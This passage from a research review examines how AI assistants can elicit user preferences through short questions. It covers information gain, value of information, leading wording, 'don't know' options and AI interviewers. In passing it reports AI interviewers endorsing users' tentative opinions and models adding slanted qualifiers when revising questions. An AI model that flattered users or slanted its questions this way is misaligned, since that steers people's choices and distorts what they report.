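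The experiment also shows why people can't simply write down what they want. Those who described their taste in articles first rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7, then lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test articles. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one ending in ".edu". Questions can bring up cases that people wouldn't have thought of.

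But a language model can also ask bad questions. When Li, Tamkin and colleagues tried Mixtral, an open-weights model, it learned that one person liked post-apocalyptic fiction and asked about little else. After more than ten questions, the person asked to talk about running instead, and Mixtral asked whether they had read about how running builds resilience in post-apocalyptic scenarios.

### Keeping track of what the answers mean

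GATE keeps no explicit record of how much each thing matters to the user or how sure the model is. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added one. In their system, OPEN, a language model lists ten features of a news article, such as whether it discusses science. A statistical model then gives each feature a range of plausible weights. It assumes that someone choosing between articles A and B picks A with probability

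P(A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

where *V* is the sum of the weights of an article's features. If A is worth one unit more than B, the person picks A about 73% of the time. OPEN considers comparisons between two pairs of features and chooses the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most. A language model turns this into an ordinary question with two sample articles, and OPEN updates the weights after each answer.

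In an experiment with about 40 people per version, OPEN predicted choices between real *New York Times* articles better than a language model alone. Its predictions became much worse when people had to read the comparison as a list of numbers, and one participant was "thoroughly confused" but clicked anyway.

Handa and colleagues also had people rank the features by importance, and these rankings predicted their choices poorly. This suggests that "What matters most to you?" is a weak micro-query and that a system learns more from a concrete comparison. But OPEN was tested on comparisons, the same format it learned from. Preference reversals are a reason to doubt that weights learned this way would be as good at predicting the prices people put on things.

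OPEN's formula accounts for people answering inconsistently when two options are close, but not for the effect of how the language model words the question. If the model described one article as "fascinating", OPEN would count the effect of that word as interest in the article's subject.

### Using what similar people want

An assistant can ask fewer questions by inferring several preferences from one answer. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called Pep and later renamed CAPE. "Cold start" means the assistant has no history for this user. Pep first learns which preferences go together from the complete preference profiles of many simulated users. It then asks a new user up to five questions, chosen for information gain, and predicts the rest of the profile.

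In one example, Pep asks two users whether they want a conversational tone. It next suggests humour to the user who says yes, and asks the user who says no about formal definitions. Different answers led Pep to ask different follow-up questions 39% to 62% of the time. Bose and colleagues compared Pep with a language model they had trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the final response suited the user. That model's follow-up questions changed at most 28% of the time, and on a set of maths problems it asked everyone the same questions.

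Pep averaged 80.8 and the trained model 68.5 on a scale where 0 is a generic response and 100 is a response written with the user's full profile. The first version of the paper reported that Pep needed three to five times fewer interactions, while the newer version reports a range from 2.5 times fewer on maths problems to more than 15 times fewer on tests of social reasoning and common sense.

One method asked no questions and assumed that every user had average preferences for the task. It scored between 72 and 82 on the four tests, or about 75.5 on average. Asking five well-chosen questions added about five points to that score, while the trained model scored lower than the method that asked nothing. Choosing the questions carefully mattered less than using the answers well. Once Pep had learned which preferences go together, five chosen questions were about as useful as six random ones.

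### Asking only what could change the action

Information gain measures how much an answer reduces the assistant's uncertainty, but not whether the answer matters. If the assistant thinks the traveller is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, the answer provides one bit of information, the same as a fair coin toss. The flight question provides less, about 0.88 bits, because the assistant is already 70% sure of the answer. A system that maximized information would therefore ask about the seat first. But if the wrong seat costs the traveller $10, the seat answer is worth $5, while the flight answer is worth $45. If only aisle seats are left, the seat answer is worth nothing.

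Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant, REVOIR, that makes this comparison. A language model writes several guesses at what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It also drafts possible questions. For each question, REVOIR simulates the user's reply under each guess, updates the weights, and estimates how good its next action would then be. It asks the best question only if that estimate, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the estimate for acting immediately.

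In cooking tasks where a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when given examples of other users. A language model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by around six points. A separate test with ambiguous factual questions compared REVOIR with a version that used information gain instead of value of information. With GPT-5.4-mini, both versions gave about equally good answers, but REVOIR needed fewer questions.

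Extra reasoning did not replace this calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini had to decide for itself whether to ask and was given more time to reason, it asked very few questions and its answers did not consistently improve. It seems to have used the time to compose an answer to its own interpretation of the request.

REVOIR also considers that a user may correct a mistake. When corrections were possible, it relied on them and asked less, while the other methods asked more. If the traveller can cancel a ticket for free and switching flights costs them only $5 worth of trouble, booking Flight A without asking has an expected loss of 0.3 × $5 = $1.50, so there is little point in asking. But this assumes that time-first travellers notice the 21-hour journey while they can still cancel. If half of them miss it, the expected loss rises to about $23. The choice-blindness experiments, in which many people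 accepted a choice they had never made, suggest that assistants shouldn't count on being corrected.

### When questions make the result worse

Asking questions often leads to a worse response, even though an assistant can in theory ignore an unhelpful answer. For PrefDisco, Li and colleagues had 21 models respond to simulated users on ten kinds of task, once without asking anything and once after asking up to five questions. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and task (29%), the response after questioning suited the user less well than the one given without asking.

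Models that asked more questions tended to do better (*r* = 0.445), but they may have been better at the task in other ways. When Li and colleagues made models ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more improved results on social reasoning but worsened them on maths and science.

Part of the problem is that models handle the answers badly. They solved 65.2% of the problems when they didn't try to personalize, 61.8% when given the user's full profile at the start, and 60.1% when they had to ask. About two-thirds of the drop in accuracy therefore occurred even when the models had the profile and didn't need to ask. A model that knows a user dislikes advanced maths may avoid a method it needs and then fail to find another. The value-of-information formula assumes that the assistant takes the best action after hearing the reply, and these models often didn't. They date from 2025 or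 earlier, so current models may do better.

### Simulated users can't be led

Real people answered the questions in some experiments and a program answered them in others, which matters a great deal for micro-queries.

| System or test | Who answered | Where the answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | 388 people | Their own preferences, in their own words |
| OPEN | About 40 people per version | Their own choices between two kinds of article |
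| Pep | Simulated users | A stored value for each preference |
| PrefDisco | Simulated users | A language model with a written profile |
| REVOIR | Simulated users | A language model that knew what the user wanted |

Each simulated user has a fixed preference before the assistant asks, and the program is designed to report it. In the flight example, this means setting *s* to zero. In a simulation, a neutral question and the one about the "exhausting layover" would therefore both be worth $45, even if the loaded one were worth only $17 with real travellers. Training an assistant on such users does nothing to discourage leading questions. CoShop, a simulated shopping task by Saracay and colleagues, is one partial exception because it is meant for buyers who form preferences as they shop.

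A language model playing a user might respond to loaded wording too, but not necessarily as a person would. Li, Tamkin and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated people. The simulation was a good guide to which methods worked best for articles and emails, but not for moral judgments. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against human judges, who agreed with it about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This is evidence that the program can recognize a suitable answer once it knows what the user wants, but not that real users know what they want. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out noisy, inconsistent and changing preferences, and preferences that users haven't formed yet.

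Li, Tamkin and colleagues checked whether GPT-4's questions had influenced real people. They compared how often people said "yes" to each test case after answering questions and after writing a description, and saw no shift. This is mildly reassuring, but they compared averages, which could stay the same if the questions pushed some people towards "yes" and others towards "no". GPT-4 also wasn't set up to favour particular answers, as a shopping assistant built to sell products might be.

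### Choosing the moment

The burden a question places on the user is harder to estimate than the question's value. In its test with factual questions, REVOIR applied a penalty based on length, and at one of its main settings, there was no penalty for questions of up to 100 words and answers of up to 50. Our eight-word question about the layover would carry no penalty, whether it reached the traveller at their desk or woke them at night.

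The best evidence on timing comes from experience sampling, a method where researchers send people short questions on their phones during everyday life. *Effect of experience sampling schedules on response rate and recall accuracy* (Van Berkel et al., 2019) compared questions sent at random times, at fixed intervals, and when people unlocked their phones. The questions were about phone use, so the researchers could check the answers against the phone's records. People responded more often and remembered more accurately when the question came as they unlocked the phone, probably because they were already looking at the screen and not yet absorbed in something else.

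This was a small study, and a larger one found less. In *Side effects of experience sampling protocols*, Reiter, Sakel and colleagues followed 395 people for four weeks and varied when and how the questions arrived. Timing affected how likely people were to respond, probably because some times of day are more convenient, but the feelings they reported didn't differ between schedules. A badly timed micro-query may therefore be more likely to go unanswered than to get a distorted answer. Neither study asked people to make a choice, though, and a hurried choice between two flights could be more sensitive to timing than a report of one's mood.

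Asking users questions often may burden them less than asking many at once. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, students answered questionnaires of 30 or 60 items several times a day. The longer questionnaire burdened them more and led to fewer and worse answers, while more frequent prompts had none of these effects. This favours single questions over long forms. But the students had agreed to take part in a study, and even their shorter questionnaire was far longer than the four or five questions ChatGPT asks shoppers.

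An assistant also has to decide when to ask, because the user is often easier to reach early on, while the assistant knows more later. Just after typing the request, the traveller is still at the screen, but the assistant hasn't searched yet and can only ask something general, such as how much they care about arriving early. Ten minutes later, it knows that the choice is between saving $240 and saving seven hours, but the traveller may be in a meeting. If the search takes seconds, the assistant should search first. If it takes an hour, it could start by asking about the budget and the wedding dinner, which the traveller already knows about, and ask about the $240 and the seven hours after the search.

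### Why users stop answering

A user who cares about the result may still have good reason to stop answering before the assistant runs out of questions. Park, Donahue and Raghavan point out in *When to Ask a Question* that people use AI tools to save effort, so they rationally settle for something good enough once further instructions would take more effort than they are worth. The gains from further questions also shrink. With a small language model, REVOIR's answers to the factual questions scored 0.537 out of 1 when it asked roughly two questions and 0.553 when it asked between five and six, so more than three extra questions added only 0.016.

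A user who skips a question may still have a preference. They may not care enough to make the effort of answering, or they may expect the assistant to guess correctly. The assistant then defaults to what most people want, which suits some users much better than others.

Park and colleagues show this with a simple model. A task involves *n* yes-or-no preferences, and users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Each of a user's preferences departs from the group's usual taste with probability *p*. If the assistant asks *k* questions and then guesses *B* of the remaining preferences wrongly, the user's benefit is

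*n* − *k* − *B*

so answering a question costs as much as one wrong guess. Suppose there are ten preferences, the groups are equally large, and *p* is 0.1. Without asking, the assistant gets half of the preferences right, for a benefit of 5. One question usually reveals the user's group, and the expected benefit rises to about 7.4. If *p* is 0.4, one answer says little about the others, and the benefit of asking drops to about 4.7, so it is better not to ask.

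Now suppose one group contains 90% of users and *p* is again 0.1. If the assistant asks nothing and assumes that everyone belongs to the majority, the average benefit is 8.2. One question would lower it to about 7.4, and more questions would lower it further, so an assistant that maximizes the average asks none. Majority members then get a benefit of 9 out of 10, and minority members get 1.

The best number of questions therefore depends on how much weight the designer gives to the users with the worst results. Park and colleagues tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each question as 0.3 times as bad as a wrong guess. Four questions gave the best average result. As they put more weight on the people with the worst results, the best number rose to nine and then to all ten.

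The designer's own interests can also increase the number of questions. A user benefits from a question only if the answer improves something they want, usually their current task. A company may also want the answer to build a profile or train a model, so it can benefit from a question that does nothing for the user, such as a choice between two nearly identical responses. If the company counts those benefits and the user bears the effort of answering, its assistant will ask more often than the user would like.

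## How should a short question be worded and laid out?

Survey researchers have remedies for most of the biases a question can cause, and an assistant can use nearly all of them. The remedies usually make a question longer or harder to answer, which matters more when the question interrupts a task. Researchers have tested few of them on micro-queries, so the main reason to use some of them is the size of the bias they should remove.

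### Words and numbers

The easiest way to fix a leading question is to replace an adjective with the fact behind it. If "the exhausting layover" becomes "21 hours in total", travellers can judge for themselves how tiring it would be. People also respond differently to the verbs "allow" and "forbid", so an assistant could avoid both by offering two buttons, "Show long layovers" and "Hide long layovers".

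The evidence for neutral wording is uneven, because the finding that the verb used to describe a car crash changes people's estimates of speed has mostly failed to replicate. But neutral wording takes little effort, and its main risk is leaving out something useful. A friend who had made a trip would warn a first-time traveller that it was exhausting. An assistant can give the same warning by stating a fact, such as that the layover lasts from midnight until seven in the morning.

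A question about a trade-off should also state both sides. "Would you like to arrive seven hours sooner?" and "Would you like to save $240?" are both accurate, but each leaves out half of the trade-off. Zheng and colleagues' format, with one benefit and one downside for each option, is a good model, although they didn't compare it with a one-sided version. The evidence for stating both sides is indirect. In the basketball experiment, the framing didn't sway people who knew the sport well, and stating both sides gives users a little knowledge about their choice, though it also gives them more to read.

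Numbers belong in a question if the decision depends on them. The traveller needs to see both fares, but a $500 upgrade that nobody is considering can only act as an anchor. If the assistant needs a budget before it searches, an empty box is safer than a list of price bands, though the traveller then has to come up with a figure and may have no idea what flights cost. Once the assistant has found flights, it can show the real fares.

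### Setting out the options

A question such as "Which flight would you prefer?", with the two flights as the answers, is what survey researchers call a forced choice. It gives people no statement to agree with and no "not" to overlook. It should have helped in the experiment by Chandrashekar and colleagues, where most people seemed to miss the "NOT" in "Do NOT notify me". Buttons labelled "Notify me" and "Don't notify me" would have shown them what each tap did. However, a forced choice makes people read two descriptions, and those who see no difference have to invent one unless they are offered another reply.

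Asking an open question first can catch answers that a menu leaves out. In Schuman and Presser's survey about jobs, the menu left out most of the answers people gave to the open question. An assistant might begin with "Is there anything this trip has to fit around?", and the wedding guest would mention the dinner. The open question has to come first because people who have seen a list tend to answer from it. But it adds typing and a second interruption, and someone who has just written about the dinner will be thinking about arriving rested when they choose a flight. Developers can spare most users this by asking a few hundred people the open question during design and building the menu from their answers.

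Shuffling the options stops one flight from always getting the top position. Suppose 200 of 1,000 travellers have no view and tap whatever is on top, and 70% of the other 800 prefer Flight A. If Flight A is always on top, 760 people choose it; if Flight B is, only 560 do. With a random order, about 660 choose Flight A, and 66% is fairly close to the 70% among people who have a view. Randomising therefore helps a company that wants to know what travellers prefer in general, or that trains a model on their answers, but it doesn't help the individual traveller, since the 200 with no view still get whichever flight happened to be on top.

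Assistants can certainly do this. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, describe an AI interviewer that phoned Americans, read each question exactly as written, and randomised the order of questions and answers in surveys of up to 123 questions. Some lists shouldn't change order, such as price bands, and a regular user who expects the cheap flight on top may tap the wrong one. With speech, it also helps to keep the list short. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a review of AI voice interviewers, point to concerns that listeners favour the first or last option more as the list grows. (Both papers have co-authors from a company that builds such interviewers.)

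The assistant should leave every option unticked unless the user needs a fallback, for example because a fare expires at midnight. In the recent organ donation experiment, people seemed more likely to choose whichever option was the default. Leaving everything blank requires one tap per question, which adds up on a form with four or five. If a default is necessary, the assistant can label it openly: "If you don't reply by 11 p.m., I'll book the $900 flight because it costs less." The label may not reduce the default's influence, since a stated reason can make the default sound even more like advice.

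The look of the screen matters too. For *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people interfaces that an AI tool had generated for tasks such as planning an event. Once the researchers asked what they would change, the participants made 332 requests. Some said the polished look had made the design seem settled, and one said that after seeing it, "nothing better comes to mind". The paper lists six things a designer can vary when asking users what they want: how finished an example looks, how noticeable the question is, how insistent it is, how much it covers, how often it appears, and where it appears.

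Remarks from ten people are weak evidence, but the advice is plausible. An assistant that illustrates page layouts with small mock-ups should probably draw rough ones, even though a sketch shows the user less of the final result. A completed booking page for Flight B with a "Confirm" button would be a poor way to ask which flight someone wants.

### The dispute over "don't know"

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer "don't know" as an answer. Supporters say that people with no opinion then feel no pressure to make one up, which keeps non-attitudes out of the data. Critics say that it encourages satisficing, because people who have a view, or could work one out, choose "don't know" to save effort.

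Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, compared these arguments in nine experiments within three household surveys. People were more likely to choose the no-opinion option if they had less education, answered in secret instead of aloud, had reached the later questions, or were making little effort. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. If the option had been screening out people with nothing to say, removing it should have added random answers and lowered consistency. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that offering a no-opinion option may not improve the data and may lose some meaningful opinions.

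*Estimating public opinion from surveys* questions the satisficing account, which it describes as conventional wisdom, noting that the data came from face-to-face and telephone interviews around 1990. People also choose "don't know" for reasons that have little to do with ignorance or laziness. *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior* repeats a list by Krosnick and Fabrigar that includes being torn, being neutral when there is no neutral answer to choose, and not understanding the question or the scale. The paper adds that studies still disagree about whether offering "don't know" affects data quality.

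The consistency test can't establish that someone had a preference before being asked, because a person who builds a preference from the same cues each time will also answer consistently. Krosnick and colleagues' result therefore shows that people who would have said "no opinion" can give usable answers, but not that they had those answers before the question.

The dispute is easier to settle for an assistant, which can offer several replies and act differently on each. If the user picks "Either is fine", the assistant can book the cheaper flight and store no preference. After "Not sure yet", it can show the landing times or ask whether to hold the fare, and after "Something else", it should search again. A survey that combines all three under "don't know" loses these distinctions.

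The extra replies can still lead to wrong bookings, as the example of the 1,000 travellers shows. If the menu contains only the two flights in random order, about 340 people choose Flight B, of whom 240 want the faster flight and 100 have no view. This means 29% of the "prefers shorter flights" entries in user profiles have no basis. Adding "Not sure yet" removes those 100 entries if everyone without a view taps it. But suppose a fifth of the people who do have a view also tap it to save effort, and the assistant then books Flight A for them. Forty-eight of them would have wanted Flight B, and at the earlier figure of $150 per mistake, they lose $7,200 in total. Adding the option is therefore worthwhile if the assistant stores the answers for years, but not if it uses them only for this booking.

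Groeneman (2011), in *Some Reflections on "Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls"*, sensibly suggests that surveys should leave out "don't know" only if nearly everyone can be expected to have a view already. That condition holds for a frequent flyer choosing between a window and an aisle seat, but not for the wedding guest choosing between the two flights.

A single follow-up may recover some of the lost answers. In Leybzon and colleagues' pilot, the interviewer gently asked once more after a "don't know", but the pilot was too small to show whether the second answers were any good. More than one follow-up is a mistake. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) had five AI interviewers question 450 people and found that repeated questions were the most common failure in the interviews people liked least. One participant complained, "This is the sixth time you've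 asked me the same question".

### Text, pairs, ratings and rankings

A short question can ask for free text, a choice between two options, a rating or a ranking. One way to compare the last three is by the maximum information an answer can carry. In bits, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. A choice between two options carries at most 1 bit, a rating from 1 to 5 at most 2.3, and a ranking of four items at most 4.6, since four items can be ranked in 24 ways.

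| Format | Example | Effort | Information gained | Exposure to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open text | "What matters to you on this trip?" | High, especially on a phone | Can include things no menu would list, such as the wedding dinner | No options to sway the answer, but it depends on what comes to mind, and the assistant may misread it |
| Pair of options | "$900 and 21 hours, or $1,140 and 14 hours?" | Low | Up to 1 bit, directly about the decision | Which options appear, how the assistant describes them, and in what order |
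| Rating | "How important is a short trip, from 1 to 5?" | Low | Up to 2.3 bits, but nothing about what the user would give up | The range, numbers and labels of the scale |
| Ranking | "Put price, duration, stops and landing time in order of importance." | Grows quickly with the list | Up to 4.6 bits for four items, but not how far apart they are | The starting order, and forced differences between equals |

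The number of bits in an answer is a poor guide to how useful it is. Choosing between two flights gives the least information of the three formats, but it is the only one that settles which flight to book. Someone who ranks price above duration may still think saving seven hours is well worth $240, and someone who rates a short trip 4 out of 5 may not think so. This could explain why rankings predicted choices so poorly in Handa and colleagues' experiment.

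Open text did well in the experiment by Li, Tamkin and colleagues. However, *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites work by Barari and colleagues in which AI follow-ups to open answers made the answers more specific but also made the survey more burdensome and led more people to drop out.

The assistant also has to interpret the text. In the first round of Leybzon and colleagues' phone survey, people who had to choose between "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" sometimes said "liberal", and the AI recorded "somewhat liberal" without checking. The developers then changed the AI to ask which they meant. A flight assistant could make the same mistake by treating "I'd rather not be wrecked when I land" as an order for Flight B.

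A choice between two options is usually the best format once the assistant has narrowed the decision to a few real options. Open text is better when the assistant doesn't yet know what to offer. Ratings and rankings suit research on many people more than a decision about one trip.

### How well do language models write questions?

These remedies help only if the language model that writes the question applies them. Models write good questions by ordinary standards. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, studied interviews in which software analysts find out what people want from a product. Four trained interviewers asked people how they look for apartments, restaurants, hiking trails or clinics. The researchers picked 20 of the interviewers' follow-up questions, gave GPT-4o the conversation before each one, and had it write its own question.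 One group of 64 people rated the interviewers' questions and another 64 rated GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's questions scored 0.2 points higher on six-point scales for relevance, clarity and informativeness, but these differences could be due to chance.

Shen and colleagues then listed 14 common interviewer mistakes, such as using jargon, asking questions that are too long or vague, and not following up on an unclear answer. GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions to avoid particular mistakes. Raters who didn't know which questions GPT-4o had written preferred its question in 87 of 128 pairs (68%).

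This is a fairly low standard, because only one analyst represented the humans, and the raters judged the questions without having to answer them. The analyst also thought that 27 of 30 sampled questions from the original interviewers could mean more than one thing. More importantly for micro-queries, none of the 14 mistakes concerns leading wording. A leading question such as "Would you like to avoid the exhausting layover?" could do well in this test because it is short, relevant and free of jargon.

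Asking a model to improve a question can introduce bias. Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, had GPT-4o write statements about trust in the US government for people to agree or disagree with. GPT-4o then tested the statements on 50 simulated Americans, looked for problems in their replies, and revised ten of the statements. One revision changed "I feel confident" that Congress would deal with pressing issues to "I hold a cautious optimism". Someone with complete confidence in Congress could agree with the first version but might have to reject the second. Another revision changed a statement that Congress acted in citizens' interests to say that it put those interests "over political agendas".

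The researchers showed both versions to 238 people online and 13 experts, who rated them on five-point scales.

| | Original | Revised | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, online participants | 3.50 | 3.48 | Yes |
| Bias, experts | 2.83 | 3.13 | Unlikely |
| Clarity, online participants | 3.16 | 2.86 | Unlikely |
| Clarity, experts | 3.61 | 2.95 | Unlikely |

Simulated Americans complained that the statements were too general, so GPT-4o added qualifiers, each of which gave people something else to react to. Experts rated the revised statements as more biased. Online participants saw no difference in bias on average, though one complained that the adjectives made the revised statements "a little leading". Both groups found the revised statements less clear. In a second study, GPT-4o revised five questions from an American climate survey for South Africans, who found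 the new versions slightly clearer and less biased, but the differences were small enough that they could be due to chance. Adapting a tested question for a new audience may be safer than trying to improve an untested one.

Simulated people are also unreliable for testing how question order affects answers. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), up to 14% of simulated people changed an answer when the same questionnaire ran twice in the same order, and up to 32% did when the order was random. A developer who sees such a change in a simulation can't assume that real users would react the same way.

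### What AI interviewers get wrong

AI models that conduct whole survey or research interviews give some idea of how models question real people. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 interviews by a voice model that was told to ask one question at a time. The model asked two or more in 28.7% of the turns that contained a question, and people often answered only the first. If a flight assistant asks "Do you mind a long layover, and is price important?", a "yes" could answer either half.

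The model also endorsed people's tentative opinions. After a student suggested that companies might train new staff with AI simulations, it replied that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes" and only then asked about possible downsides. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between encouraging people to continue and agreeing with what they say. When an assistant asks two questions in a row, "Great choice!" after the first answer may influence the second, while "Thanks, that helps" is harmless.

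Researchers disagree about how often AI interviewers ask leading questions. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) compared two AI interviewers in interviews with 70 workers. The SparkMe system plans its follow-ups around what the person has said, while MimiTalk sticks more closely to a script. Another model checked the questions for leading content and gave both systems about 2.96 out of 3, with only five questions receiving the lowest mark.

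Five human experts who read 20 of the transcripts were less impressed. They thought SparkMe followed up on people's answers much better, but said its questions were sometimes wordy, had several parts, or framed the topic heavily. MimiTalk's questions were generally shorter and more neutral. The experts also scored MimiTalk higher for not imposing assumptions (4.20 against 3.75 out of 5), although with so few transcripts, that gap could be due to chance. Tailoring a question to what someone has just said makes it more relevant but also gives the model more chances to slant it.

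Even interview researchers don't fully agree on what counts as leading. In Ivey and colleagues' study, three experts judged interviewers' behaviour, including whether their questions were leading, and their agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Interviewees won't reliably point out a bad question either. Those who felt uncomfortable often mentioned it only in the survey afterwards.

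The safest remedy is for the model to write less. *AInterviewer* (Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can ask a researcher's main questions word for word and have a model generate only the follow-ups. A travel assistant could likewise use a fixed question, "Which flight would you prefer?", and let the model fill in the fares and durations. People could then review the wording once for all users. But a fixed question works only for choices the developer foresaw, and a coding agent faces new ones all the time.

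For those, Zhang and colleagues suggest checking each question before the user hears it. Because this takes time, they would run the check while the person is still talking. A text assistant could run it while a search finishes. The check should easily catch double questions and missing prices, but it will be less reliable for slanted wording, because the automated audit found little compared with the experts.

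### Rewriting the flight question

The assistant originally asked, "Would you like to avoid the exhausting layover?" and offered only "yes" and "no" as answers. Four changes fix most of the question's problems.

| Step | Question | Possible replies | Fault removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Would you like the flight with the shorter layover?" | Yes / No | Loaded words ("avoid", "exhausting") |
| 2 | "Would you pay $240 more for a flight that takes 14 hours instead of 21?" | Yes / No | Hidden price |
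| 3 | "Which flight would you prefer?" | $900, 21 hours / $1,140, 14 hours | The pull of "yes", and treating one flight as the starting point |
| 4 | "Which flight would you prefer?" | The same two flights / Either is fine / Not sure yet / Something else | Having to pick one of the two flights |

In the last version, the flights appear in random order with neither ticked, and the other replies stay at the bottom. This fits Anthropic's format, with "Something else" as the choice that accepts typed text. The question now has five words instead of eight. The answers are longer, but they contain the facts the traveller needs.

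The final version still isn't neutral. One flight has to be listed first, and the fare comes before the duration in both. The prominence effect also remains because the traveller has to choose between the flights. A traveller who picks Flight B here might name less than $240 if the assistant asked how much extra they would pay for it.

The assistant also decided which facts to show and how to express them. Flight B sounds like a bargain when described as costing 27% more and taking a third less time, but it may sound expensive when described as costing $34 for every hour saved. Showing only the totals avoids both descriptions but leaves the arithmetic to the traveller. Neither option includes the landing time, which the wedding guest needs to know before choosing.

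## How can a system help a user form a preference without choosing it for them?

Even a well-worded question is no use to someone who doesn't know enough to answer it. The guest flying to a sister's wedding has never spent a night in an airport and may not have thought about when each flight lands. An assistant can help by showing or explaining something before it asks, but its choice of what to show or explain can push the guest towards one of the flights.

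### Questions, examples and explanations

Saracay and colleagues argue that different features of a product call for different kinds of help. In their example, someone buying hiking boots can state a size and a budget straight away, but may not know that boots can run narrow or wide, or that lug depth (the depth of the tread) affects which terrain they can safely walk on. A buyer who doesn't know what lug depth affects can't give a useful answer when asked which depth they want.

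The classification they use comes from the economics of information. The flight examples in the last column are additions.

| Type of feature | What helps the user form a preference | Shopping | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price or size | The budget for the trip |
| Experience | Examples to react to | Sequins, or a slogan on the front | Two real itineraries with the times of each leg |
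| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Whether both legs are on one ticket, which affects who pays if the traveller misses the connection |

Saracay and colleagues build this into a model of users called CoPref. At turn *t* of a conversation, the user has preferences about only some features, a set called *S*<sub>*t*</sub>. The set starts small and gains a feature when the assistant brings that feature up in a suitable way. A question is enough for a search feature, but a credence feature needs an explanation. When the user chooses a product, they judge it only on the features in the set.

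Saracay and colleagues tested the idea with 25 people, who imagined buying a sweater with an AI assistant's help. Each participant got a question about each of ten features, such as the neckline or the material, and could answer it, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once, and 11 wanted examples for some features and explanations for others. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

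People also differed in the help they needed. Gender was the only feature everyone treated the same way, so a shop can't use one set of feature labels for all its customers.

The 85% and 75% are weaker evidence than they look, because any answer that wasn't blank counted as a preference. Someone who asked to see necklines and then gets the same question again will probably feel obliged to write something. Everyone who asked for help received it, so we can't compare them with people who were only asked the question a second time. We also don't know whether other examples would have led to other preferences, which matters most if the aim is to help without steering.

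### A test with a hidden answer

CoShop, the benchmark that accompanies CoPref, tests AI models on 300 simulated shoppers looking for clothes, films or books. A model has up to five turns to talk to a shopper, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, knowing only about the features that came up in a suitable way. The model succeeds if the shopper picks the right item, so it has to find that item and teach the shopper enough to recognize it.

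Five models did badly at helping shoppers form preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper develop them. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three product categories. Newer models have replaced these and may do better.

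All five models hardly ever explained anything (the median number of explanations was zero), even though their instructions summarized the theory about search, experience and credence features. They showed examples, but tended to describe them using features the shopper had already mentioned. In 35% of GPT-4.1-mini's conversations, the shopper asked for more detail about an item and learned nothing new.

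Saracay and colleagues then replaced the models' descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue, which raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36% to 46%. This suggests that assistants could help more by describing items more fully. But the shoppers were simulated and read everything. An item of clothing in CoShop has about 37 relevant features and a film about 88, and a real person would stop reading long before the end of a complete description.

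Like the other simulations described earlier, CoShop fixes each user's preferences in advance. Each shopper has a hidden target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly, and prefers whatever features that item has. If the target is a wool sweater, an explanation of fabrics leads the shopper to prefer wool, even if the explanation was slanted towards acrylic. The shopper is discovering existing preferences rather than forming new ones. A model trained on CoShop could therefore learn to explain more, but it couldn't learn to explain fairly, because a slanted explanation doesn't change what the shopper prefers.

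CoShop's method for assigning features to types is also rough. It treats a feature as credence if the customer seldom chose it in the past or if it is rare in the catalogue. The author's name is therefore a credence feature for all 100 book buyers, although nobody needs a technical explanation to know that they like an author. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that they also simplify by assuming that one example or explanation is always enough and that shoppers never change their minds afterwards.

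### Asking about attributes or showing items

An assistant can ask about an attribute ("What kinds of movies do you enjoy?") or show items ("Which of these two would you rather watch?"). Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, studied which approach people prefer at different points in a conversation. They gave 328 people scripted conversations covering eight stages, from vague wishes to specific ones, and had them choose the assistant's next reply. People mostly chose attribute questions in the early stages, but chose items more often than attributes in the later ones. Only 21% thought attribute questions would be enough in every situation, and 25% thought items would be.

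Xia and colleagues also had people label existing conversations about films. Where a turn called for a question about preferences, the labellers most often chose a mixture of items and attributes (47%), followed by items alone (29%) and attributes alone (24%). They often disagreed about whether a turn called for a question at all. Their agreement was 0.244, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

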